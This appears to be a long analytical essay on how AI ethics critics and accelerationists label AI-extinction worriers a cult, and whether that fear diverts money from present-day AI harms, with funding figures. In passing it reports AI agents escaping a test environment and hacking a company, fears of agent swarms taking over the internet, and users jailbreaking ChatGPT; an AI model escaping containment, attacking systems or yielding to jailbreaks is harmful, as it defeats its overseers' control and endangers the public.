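The critics give two accounts of the people who warn about extinction. In one, the warners are sincere but misguided, caught up in a faith that makes them feel like saviors. In the other, companies knowingly use the fear to sell products and escape the law.

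Gebru has given both. In 2023 she talked about a secular religion. In October 2026, two days after Trump and the heads of several AI companies announced voluntary safety standards, she told Democracy Now! that tech leaders were making "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning that they wanted to shape the rules to their own advantage. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes her as saying that these leaders market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how faulty they are. She says they then lobby to police themselves so that courts will not hold them liable under existing law. At the Truthdig event, she had already pointed out that OpenAI asked the US Congress for regulation, then talked about leaving the European Union when the EU moved to regulate it.

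There is also some evidence that the fear is sincere. The journalist Karen Hao, a critic of the industry who wrote a book about OpenAI, describes "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* (2026), she adds that the concept of AGI has no scientific grounding. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit, granted that there is "a bunch of reason to be cynical" about the chief executives. But he told Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that they sincerely think they risk losing control of the technology, and that this could end in extinction. Bourgon does not sell AI models, though the executives' warnings do help his cause.

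Both accounts can be true at once, most obviously of different people. Hinton left Google before he began his warnings, and an academic who fears AI has no customers to impress. Both can also be true of the same person. Duran suggested this to Gebru when he described people who already have an apocalyptic mindset, want to be heroes, and work among venture capitalists looking for the biggest possible payoff. People often find it easy to believe things that make them money. Nobody has to lie, because investors can prefer founders whose sincere beliefs make the product sound enormous.

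The two accounts support different parts of the argument, though, and a critic who switches between them can seem to have proved more than they have. If the fear is a sincere faith with grounds as poor as the critics say, that helps to show that present-day harms have a better claim to resources. If the fear is a cynical tactic, that helps to show that it draws attention, since that is the tactic's purpose. A cynical motive doesn't show that the fear is baseless, because a company can exploit a real danger as easily as an invented one. The tactic account also weakens step 4, because a company that uses talk of extinction to fend off rules on its current products would presumably find another way to do so without that talk, such as warning about lost jobs or China.

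It is also hard to say what would count against the cynics' account. Gebru told Duran that the companies were talking up the danger because of coming stock market listings and the defense contracts they want, and that "now they're using it as an excuse not to IPO". Both claims could be true, but if warnings are a tactic both when a company is about to sell shares and when it puts off selling them, a critic should say what a sincere warning would look like. A reasonable test is whether a company accepts rules that go against its immediate interests, such as disclosing its training data or taking on liability for what its products do. Gebru's remark about OpenAI and the EU applies roughly this test, and by her account OpenAI failed it.

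### The Nature editorial and its critics

The best-known version of the diversion claim that does not mention faith is a 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete to build and control it, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It says this image also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation about AI. The editorial adds that an arms race over AI-powered weapons is already under way and could cause a kind of catastrophe that talk of doomsday mostly ignores.

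Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, object above all to the editorial's closing claim that "[f]earmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They accuse the journal of a "serious failure of judgement" because it never considered what would happen if it were wrong. Their abstract argues that people expect influential actors to weigh the consequences of error, and that this matters more when there is no robust global regulation of AI. This is a fair criticism. If Nature is wrong, the world may neglect a danger that could kill everyone. But the safety advocates could also be wrong, in which case the harm is whatever they took from other causes, and nobody can say how large that is without first finding out whether they took anything.

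Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument from a piece in Nature and similar ones in the press. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that talk of existential risk distracts from present-day harms because it increases hype and investment, lets tech executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies turn the discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone if it did happen.

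They accept that investment has soared. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but reply that tobacco and energy executives dominated policy in their industries too, and usually played down the risks.

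Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies keep steering the discussion toward the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. Whistleblowers also alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which would be odd for a company trying to spread alarm. Among politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported".

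That verdict seems right about how little evidence the press articles offered, but it is weaker as evidence that no distraction took place. The veto, for instance, shows that Newsom was not preoccupied with catastrophic risk, but California's legislature had to pass the bill first, so lawmakers had spent time on it. The paper also relies on a 2023 study by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew in the months after that spring's open letters. This counts against the claim that interest collapsed, but it does not show that interest would have grown no faster without the talk of extinction, which is the question in step 4. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

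The paper concedes that some distraction is possible. If a company's talk of the future is very abstract and explicitly belittles current harms, it could draw people away from those harms. Some technical work also involves a direct choice, because time an engineer spends on one problem is not available for another. Someone worried about biased decisions may want engineers to clean a model's training data, while someone worried about a rogue superintelligence may think that cleaning data will do nothing to stop it.

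### Does one cause's gain have to be another's loss?

Step 3 is the claim that fear of AI extinction diverts resources, and Häggström thinks the critics have assumed this too quickly. He considers two neighboring fields, such as AI safety and AI ethics, that together make up a larger field concerned with AI's effects on society. If the larger field has a fixed supply of attention and money, ethics must lose whatever safety gains. But more attention to safety might also make people take the whole field more seriously and increase the supply.

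If safety gains an amount *a*, and this causes the total supply of resources to grow by *g*, then ethics changes by *g* − *a*. With a fixed supply, *g* is zero and ethics loses *a*. If safety gains 10 and the supply grows by 15, ethics gains 5. If the supply grows by only 4, ethics loses 6, even though the field as a whole is larger. So neither the amount safety has received nor the growth of the whole field is enough on its own for critics to establish step 3 or for safety advocates to refute it.

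Häggström calls this "an empirical question" and says it remains unanswered. He cites two early studies that favor the more hopeful model but warns that neither is conclusive, so he calls the critics' certainty premature. The answer may also differ between kinds of resource. Public interest in AI can grow a great deal, but a legislative session has a limited number of days, and a donor's annual budget may be fixed before any grantee applies.

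When Häggström began planning his essay, he expected each camp to accuse the other of taking all the attention, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". Apart from an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky, safety advocates mostly complained that the critics wanted them to be quiet. This is one safety researcher's reading of the literature. The pattern would also be unsurprising if the critics were right, because the side getting the attention has no reason to ask the other to step back.

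Häggström would rather see the two camps as allies, and there are decent technical reasons to do so. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users had worked out how to make it produce racist slurs or instructions for cooking methamphetamine, which OpenAI had tried to prevent. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote at the time that the leading AI companies "do not know how to control their AIs", and that this was a problem both for people who wanted less racist AI and for people who feared that AI would kill them. Better methods of making a system do what its builders intend would help both groups. The AI researchers Brauner and Chan argue similarly in their Time article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction.

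Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made a more detailed argument for this view before the public quarrel began. Their paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrows the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, though it need not destroy humanity itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it might lead them to use nuclear weapons or to develop something worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI may be a risk factor too, even without AGI.

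Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give most of their attention to power and information. Governments that believe they are in an AI race may skimp on safety, invest in autonomous weapons and find it harder to cooperate on anything else. Technology companies have grown so large that states struggle to regulate them. Alphabet, Google's parent, took in $183 billion in a year, which would have placed it 54th among countries ranked by GDP. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site until the two sides reached a deal. Face recognition and predictive policing give governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include surveillance because they use Ord's broad definition of existential risk, which covers a dystopia that nobody can escape as well as extinction.

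Surveillance, corporate power and military AI are also among the things Gebru and Whittaker campaign against. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, safety advocates have their own reasons to support that campaign, and money spent on limiting police use of face recognition helps both causes. How much of the dispute this resolves depends on how "existential risk" is defined. Swoboda and colleagues propose using the term mainly for extinction, which would remove much of the link through dystopia and leave mostly the arms race and its wars.

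Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their account as a hypothesis. They trace routes from present-day AI to catastrophe but do not estimate how likely any of them is, so a funder cannot use their paper to decide how to divide a budget. Whittaker would probably not want the budget divided by risk of catastrophe anyway. Someone arrested because of a faulty face match already deserves lawmakers' attention, whether or not face recognition makes human extinction more likely.

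## How do accelerationists use the same label?

Some of the people who call fear of extinction a cult want fewer rules on AI. The fullest statement of their case is "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay that Marc Andreessen published through his firm, a16z, on 6 June 2023, one week after the 22-word statement on extinction. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, reported that Andreessen wanted people to stop "freaking out". He had lawmakers particularly in mind, and Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, quotes his explanation that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington".

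### Andreessen's apocalypse cult

Andreessen thinks the fear of extinction rests on a category error. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that because it isn't alive, it has no goals and can't want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster can. Häggström's case for the risk requires only that a machine pursue some goal competently, so Andreessen's argument doesn't answer it. A chess program isn't alive either, but it still works to trap its opponent's king. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) that OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that a swarm of its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked a private company.

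Andreessen's better objection is that nobody can test the doomers' position. He asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close, and he says people usually answer that he can't prove it won't happen. Anyone who gives a probability of extinction within a decade should be able to say what they expect to see beforehand. But Andreessen doesn't say what would change his own mind.

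To explain why people believe AI could cause extinction, Andreessen borrows economists' distinction between "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban sincerely, and bootleggers profited from it. Andreessen says the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers hoped would break up the banks that were "too big to fail". In his telling, the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. He expects AI companies to use sincere doomers in the same way, to get regulation that keeps competitors out.

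He then suggests three reasons why the doomers sound so extreme. Some people who build AI are boasting about the importance of their work, as John von Neumann thought Robert Oppenheimer was doing when he expressed guilt over the atomic bomb. Others are paid to raise alarm. He thinks the rest belong to a cult, which has drawn in industry experts and wealthy donors, including, until recently, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

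Andreessen's evidence for the cult is Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, into which he inserts AI terms in square brackets. The comparison depends mostly on those insertions. Millenarian believers usually expect a perfect age in which they will be rewarded. Andreessen replaces the perfect age with AI bans, and the reward with people admitting that the doomers were right. But people who want a ban are trying to prevent a transformation, and success would leave the world much as it is now. The definition fits Andreessen at least as well, since he writes that AI able to replace all human labor would lead to "a material utopia". He also gives no evidence of how the supposed cult controls its members.

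He also attacks the AI ethics critics. He lists "AI ethicist" among the professions that pay people to be doomers, and treats worry about hate speech, misinformation and algorithmic bias as a second panic, whose supporters he calls thought police. He says this concern branched off from the fear of extinction and partly took it over under the name "AI alignment". That history is muddled, since Gebru remembers the people who feared extinction as a fringe she could avoid, and longtermists themselves use "value alignment" for the problem of giving an AGI the right values, as Torres explains in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

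Andreessen also makes a diversion claim. He says panic makes it harder to confront serious concerns, and that people could put the effort they now spend on trying to ban AI into cyberdefense, biological defense and hunting terrorists. In his view, existing law already forbids nearly every bad use of AI, and the greatest danger is that China will win the race to dominate it. The same essay argues at length that an economy has no fixed amount of work for machines and people to divide, but he doesn't ask whether the amount of effort people put into AI's dangers is fixed.

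### From the essay to official messages

David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up the theme in 2025. In August he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He argued that one model looked unlikely to dominate all the others because five American companies were competing vigorously. This counts against the fear that a single system will suddenly pull ahead, but a race between five companies could be dangerous too. By November he was calling his opponents the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase that appears alongside a supposed $1 billion plot in the headline of Roytburg's *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). Bove (2026) reported in January that Sacks equated calls for stronger safety measures with willfully abandoning the race for AI dominance.

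The theme became much more prominent in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and the Defense Department posted a graphic promoting "Americanism, not effective altruism", the Los Angeles Times reported. Three days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

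People who say "cult" are accusing others of believing something foolish, while those who say "hoax" or "orchestrated" are accusing them of deceit. In September, the people saying "cult" were outside the government. On 16 September, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data software to governments and companies, described effective altruism on Fox News as a religion and "a doomsday cult". Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) quotes him at length. His main argument was that effective altruists, who he said dominate the culture of the AI labs, had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s, before the technology existed. The age of a forecast doesn't show whether it is dogma or foresight. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative host Erickson also says a "utilitarian cult" now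 runs AI safety.

### What each side says is lost

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev sort the people who shape debates about AI into three groups: those who warn of existential risk, accelerationists, and critical scholars who stress present-day harms. The critics apply the religious label to both of the other groups. Accelerationists apply it to those who warn of existential risk, although Andreessen's term "doomers" also covers the critics.

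| | AI ethics critics | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they call a cult or religion | People who believe in AGI, whether they expect paradise or extinction | People who fear extinction, above all effective altruists |
| What they say is lost | Attention, money and laws for present-day harms | Growth, jobs, open competition and the lead over China |
| Who they say gains | AI companies and billionaires, who escape rules on what they do now | Large AI companies that want rules to keep rivals out, people paid to warn, and China |
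| How powerful they take AI to be | Far less powerful than its makers say, but already harmful | Perhaps humanity's most important invention, but a tool that people control |
| What they want done about regulation | Binding rules now on data, labor and transparency, with companies liable for harm | Few or no new rules, with existing law used against misuse |

The row on who gains has the most overlap. Both sides suspect that company heads talk about catastrophe to shape the law in their favor. Gebru thinks they want to police themselves and avoid the courts, while Andreessen thinks they want a regulator who will protect them from startups. Someone could test these suspicions by looking at the rules the companies get. Licensing that only rich firms could afford would support Andreessen's view, while the voluntary standards that Trump and several company heads announced in September 2026 look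 more like what Gebru describes.

Andreessen also has a financial interest in the answer. Paris Marx, host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, pointed out in the episode "How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley" that a venture capitalist wants to fund companies that can grow rather than see Google or Microsoft dominate. Andreessen counts people as bootleggers if they receive money for attacking AI, and an equally cynical person could ask who receives money for defending it.

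Accelerationists also disagree among themselves about who would benefit from regulation. In posts quoted by Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, Trump mocked the business sense of leaders who ask for rules that could bankrupt them, while Sacks said the same leaders wanted to form a cartel. If Trump is right, their calls for regulation look more sincere than Sacks allows.

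### Torres's "family dispute"

Torres considers doomers and accelerationists part of the same faith, and gives the example of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose name plays on effective altruism. According to *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), published in Science, its adherents see unrestricted AI progress as a solution to humanity's problems and often treat stagnation as a greater danger than uncontrolled advancement.

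Torres wrote the Truthdig article after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023. In it, they ask readers to imagine a map of ideologies, five feet by five, with accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet from both. Torres calls the accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future "more or less identical" and their quarrel a "family dispute". Torres is referring mainly to the longtermist wing of effective altruism.

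Torres finds two main differences between accelerationists and longtermists. Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos", puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or nearly zero, while many longtermists think doom is the default. Longtermists also want the government to regulate AGI research, whereas accelerationists would rather release powerful systems openly, so that a thousand good AGIs could hold a bad one in check. Torres compares this to the gun lobby's argument that good people with guns stop bad ones. On the Tech Won’t Save Us podcast, Torres called the role of government the main disagreement at one point, and later said the key difference was that longtermists emphasize the apocalypse.

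Verdon and the longtermists also have different ultimate goals. Verdon starts from the physical law that disorder (entropy) tends to increase, and from a speculative theory that life arose because it speeds this process by using up energy. He concludes that civilization should capture as much energy as possible, first from its planet, then its star, then its galaxy. Longtermists instead want to maximize moral value, such as total happiness. Torres objects that how people ought to behave doesn't follow from how the universe behaves. But the two goals lead to similar plans, since a huge population spread across the galaxy would need a great deal of energy.

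Torres's best evidence comes from people in the two movements. Yudkowsky's institute was founded to speed up the development of artificial intelligence. When someone on X asked for a version of e/acc that made exceptions for nuclear weapons, bioweapons and a few other things, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the institute, replied that the term for someone with that view was "doomer". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, said he was a doomer who agreed with e/acc about nearly everything except building human-level AI. Verdon has said that the two movements "align on quite a few things".

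Other observers have seen a religion on the accelerationist side. The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes the backlash against the AI-risk "cult" as turning into a "religion of the engineers". Marx noticed that almost every line of a later manifesto by Andreessen begins with "we believe". Torres recalled someone in the e/acc movement describing it as something like spirituality for capitalists.

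Torres makes a good case that the two movements have a common ancestry and similar hopes, but how close they are on the map depends on what it measures. Verdon and Yudkowsky want similar things for a thousand years from now, but they are at opposite ends on what governments should do next year, where Torres is close to Yudkowsky. The movements also disagree about whether AI will kill everyone, which is hard to call a minor difference. The map also has no obvious place for people outside both movements who fear extinction, such as Hinton.

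In the same podcast, Torres called effective altruism "very much a cult", a stronger charge than Gebru and Torres usually make. Torres said they could give 50 examples. The evidence they described was mostly deference, such as a LessWrong list of great thinkers that included Plato, Kant and Yudkowsky. They also said many effective altruists think longtermism is "nuts" and want nothing to do with it, which is hard to reconcile with a cult built around longtermist belief.

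### A skeptic who wants rules and an executive who warns

The table's comparison works less well for people who combine views from both columns, such as Greenwood (2026). In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, published that September, she imagines what would have happened if the United States had treated drones the way it treats AI. In reality, she writes, aviation experts spent years studying whether drones might hit passenger jets or fall on people's heads, and the government wrote rules through a long and boring process. In her alternative, the country avoids meaningful rules for the sake of innovation and spends its money on "Drone Safety Researchers" who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and use drones to wipe out life on earth.

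She is as dismissive of extinction as Andreessen, but she also mocks the lack of regulation. Accelerationists can't use the word "cult" against her, so they would have to rely on Andreessen's other argument, that big companies end up controlling their regulators, and she offers drones as a case where ordinary rulemaking happened. Her joke has a weakness, though, because aviation regulators also prepare for crashes that haven't happened yet. The jets differ from the dogs in how likely each danger is, and safety advocates would dispute that AI belongs with the dogs.

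The Townhall columnist who quotes Sankar lists privacy abuses, deepfakes and biased outputs as real risks, much as the critics do, but says existing law can punish most of them. Greenwood and the columnist both put concrete dangers ahead of distant ones, but they disagree, as the critics and accelerationists do, over whether the concrete ones need new rules.

Accelerationists find it harder to explain company heads who warn about AI while building it. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction. On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and all three kept building. Their warnings that weekend weren't necessarily about extinction. The Los Angeles Times quotes Amodei as worrying that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and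 cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The charge that doomers are a cult expecting AI to end the world does not easily explain why some of them run the companies building it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* divides doomers into true believers and a corporate camp led by Amodei, whose warnings, it says, help to hype a stock market listing. It also says that most doomers in the field are sincere. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* says that pacing would produce an "AI cartel" because smaller competitors could not afford to comply with the rules. This second charge is about market power and hardly depends on whether anyone believes in an apocalypse.

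Sacks asked why such leaders don't simply slow down, since nobody is stopping them. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* similarly finds it bizarre that the industry calls AI both inevitable and possibly fatal. The executives can reply that a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a rival, so they can sincerely want everyone to slow down but not want to do it alone. Altman said pacing would be worth its downsides, but that international coordination would need the government's help. The executives' reply is weaker if a company could slow down without losing its lead, or if it lobbies against the rules that would bind its rivals.

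Gebru and Torres's phrase "two sides of the same coin" fits executives like Amodei better than the accelerationists' "cult" label does. The AI ethics critics accuse him of building the supposed god, while the accelerationists accuse him of trying to restrain everyone else.

### Have the critics helped the accelerationists?

Accelerationists and AI ethics critics sometimes use very similar language. Sankar said that effective altruists want to create "a machine god" and that "a secular ideology" had taken over researchers' minds, while Gebru speaks of "magical machine gods" and a "secular religion". Sacks told the companies to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability, and Gebru similarly complains that they want to escape the courts.

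These parallels don't show that one side borrowed the label from the other. Andreessen credits Wikipedia for his definition and says the cult is obvious to everyone in the Bay Area. Neither he nor Sankar, in his quoted remarks, cites Gebru or Torres. Both sides could have heard the comparison from others, since Torres says members and former members of the rationalist community have called it cultish.

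The critics might still have helped the accelerationists without being copied by them. When scholars on the left and executives on the right both call a group a cult, a lawmaker may feel free to ignore it without reading its arguments. Showing that this happened would require finding an official who cited the critics when rejecting a rule, or survey evidence that their language changed people's minds. The accelerationists had many reasons of their own to oppose regulation, so the critics probably had little influence on them. The critics are more likely to have harmed themselves, since Andreessen's label for people who worry about extinction also covers people who worry about bias.

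One answer from the critics is that they mean something different by the label. On 17 September 2026, the day after Sankar's remarks, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (Maréchal, 2026) used "cult" for billionaires, including Musk, who expect all-knowing machines and want to automate away human labor. Maréchal also blames the cult for the idea that people can only adapt to AI, an idea that discourages regulation. She and Sankar were partly describing the same AI labs, but he wanted to put AI to work faster and she wanted the public to resist.

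Torres said on the podcast that calling something a religion to denigrate it is "a facile means of criticizing something", but that in this case the historical connections are extensive. That is a reasonable defense of the scholarly comparison, though a listener who hears only the word "cult" won't learn that history. Maréchal says that some of her peers dislike the acronym TESCREAL and that she is willing to use other terms, including the writer Adam Becker's "ideology of technological salvation". Becker's phrase names a belief people can examine without accusing anyone of belonging to a cult.

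## Has extinction talk taken money from work on present-day harms?

Money should be the easiest diverted resource to trace, because donors and companies publish at least some of their spending. Gebru made the funding claim in the 2023 Truthdig conversation. Ten years earlier, she said, researchers did not have to buy into the idea of saving humanity from AI just "because that's where the money comes from". By 2023, she said, believers in that idea were "at the forefront of all of the funding", and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

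Other researchers made a similar complaint to VentureBeat the day after the 22-word statement on extinction. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, said that worry is "in infinite supply" but research funding is not, and that the people most vocal about extinction were already among the best resourced. Sara Hooker, who then led the nonprofit lab Cohere for AI, said the subject took visibility and resources from researchers working on the flaws of models that millions of people use. VentureBeat quotes no example from either of them of a misdirected grant or job. Riedl said work on current harms would suffer "if only the existential risk facet of AI safety receives attention and resources". Hardly anyone proposes that, so the useful question is how much a smaller imbalance would harm that work.

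### Whose money?

Gebru groups together money spent for different purposes. Companies and their investors pay to build AI, while philanthropists fund work to prevent AI catastrophes. Other funders, mostly foundations, governments and universities, support work on present-day harms.

Her main example was Anthropic, which she said got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried. Effective altruists had persuaded him to earn as much as he could and give it away, and she understood his cause to be preventing an AI apocalypse or bringing about an AI utopia. She described the money as a gift, but he bought a stake in the company. An investor who hopes for a return compares Anthropic with other investments, not with a study of biased hiring software.

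Gebru still has a point about motive. If fear of extinction led rich people to back Anthropic, it helped to build another large AI company that needs data and cheap labor as much as its rivals do. That would be a serious complaint, perhaps worse than the charge of diversion, but it concerns the causes of present-day harms and could be true even if every researcher who studies those harms had kept their funding.

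The answer depends heavily on which spending is counted. Global investment in AI was $252.3 billion in 2024, according to figures cited by Bender (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. That year the largest safety donor, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to its AI work, so investors put in about 1,500 times as much. By Gebru's count, which includes the companies, people who believe in AGI direct a large share of the field's money, and a young researcher who wants a well-paid job will probably end up working for them. If the companies are excluded, fear of extinction accounts for a tiny fraction of AI spending, and the critics have to show that this fraction would otherwise have gone to work on bias or labor.

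### What the words "artificial intelligence" attract

Bender explains the companies' money without mentioning fear. She argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. They needed a name that would cover a mixed set of problems, including programming languages and artificial neurons, appeal to a funder, and distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics.

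Bender argues that companies still use the name "AI" to sell unrelated products. They apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, match photographs of faces, translate text and hold conversations, although engineers build each of these separately. In her view, chatbots impress people because we instinctively imagine a mind behind fluent language, and the shared name lets salespeople use that impression to sell products that have no connection to chatbots. Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) quotes her as saying that what companies mean by AI is "venture capitalists, please give us money". She notes that AI companies received 64 percent of all funding for US startups in the first half of 2025.

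The history she tells partly supports her. Governments cut their spending on AI after two unfavourable reviews, the American ALPAC report of 1966 and the British Lighthill report of 1973. During such "AI winters", researchers continued to work on speech, translation and image processing, often without calling it AI. So the name has attracted money or driven it away depending on whether it was fashionable. But investment totals don't show how much of today's money the name attracts, since investors might have put just as much into a chatbot under another label.

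If Bender is right, the pressure on researchers comes from hype about AI rather than fear of extinction. In their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, she and Hanna sympathize with scientists who feel they have to "sprinkle some 'AI' claim" on their work to get funding. A scientist can add the term to a proposal about hearing aids without believing that AI will kill anyone. People who study biased software can do the same, so the fashion for AI may have brought them money too.

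### How much the safety donors give

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

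The best overview of the other donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small funding platform, updates regularly. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
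| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders together | about 32 | about 138 |
| Sum | about 566 | about 1,850 |

These sums are rough. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses and warns that it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is $58 million higher than Coefficient's own, mainly because it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. But Manifund also notes that Coefficient's public database omits some very large AI grants, including one of $160 million. Safety donors probably gave over half a billion dollars in 2025 and will probably give two or three times as much in 2026.

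The growth in AI safety funding is recent. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017.

### How much goes to present-day harms

Money for work on AI's present-day harms is harder to add up, because much of it sits inside university salaries and the general budgets of civil rights groups. The most prominent commitment came on 1 November 2023, when ten American philanthropies said they intended to give more than $200 million to this work, without saying over how long. Spread over five years, that would be $40 million a year, about a fourteenth of what Manifund's funders gave in 2025.

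In Europe the sums are smaller. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports €2.4 million of new funding in 2025 and a record 325 proposals. Split equally, that would be about €7,400 per proposal. Demand for this funding exceeds supply. Riedl was right that the people who warn about extinction have much richer backers.

A gap of this size does not show that one side's money came from the other's. Some of the best-known critics received more funding after the spring of 2023 than before. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a rise from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased face recognition, rose from $570,000 over five years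 to $1.33 million over three, or from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year.

These are only two organizations, and foundations plan grants months ahead, so Ford may have decided on its grants before the open letters. The $200 million pledge is better evidence because it came five months after the statement on extinction. The talk of that summer clearly did not deter the ten philanthropies, which may have been responding to it or to ChatGPT. Critics could still argue that the pledge would have been larger without that talk, and records of grants can't rule this out.

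### Would the same donors have paid for bias research?

A donor's other causes are the best available guide to where its AI money would otherwise have gone. AI safety is one of about a dozen areas in which Coefficient makes grants. Coefficient increased its biosecurity giving from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. It also made the commitment named in the title of GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Manifund reports that Coefficient now donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, to keep its funding of AI policy independent of those companies' profits.

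Other safety donors have similar second choices. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34 million in 2025, with 86 percent for AI and 7 percent for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. That left about $2.4 million for everything else. In 2026 the fund added small rounds for climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement". Macroscopic also supports animal welfare and work on reason and democracy.

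So if these donors had never worried about AI, most of their money would probably have gone to malaria, pandemics and farm animals. Hardly any would have gone to Gebru's field, though a funder interested in democracy could well have paid for research on synthetic media. Most of these donors choose by asking how many lives a dollar can save or how far it can lower the risk of catastrophe, and even an excellent study of wrongful arrests does poorly by both measures.

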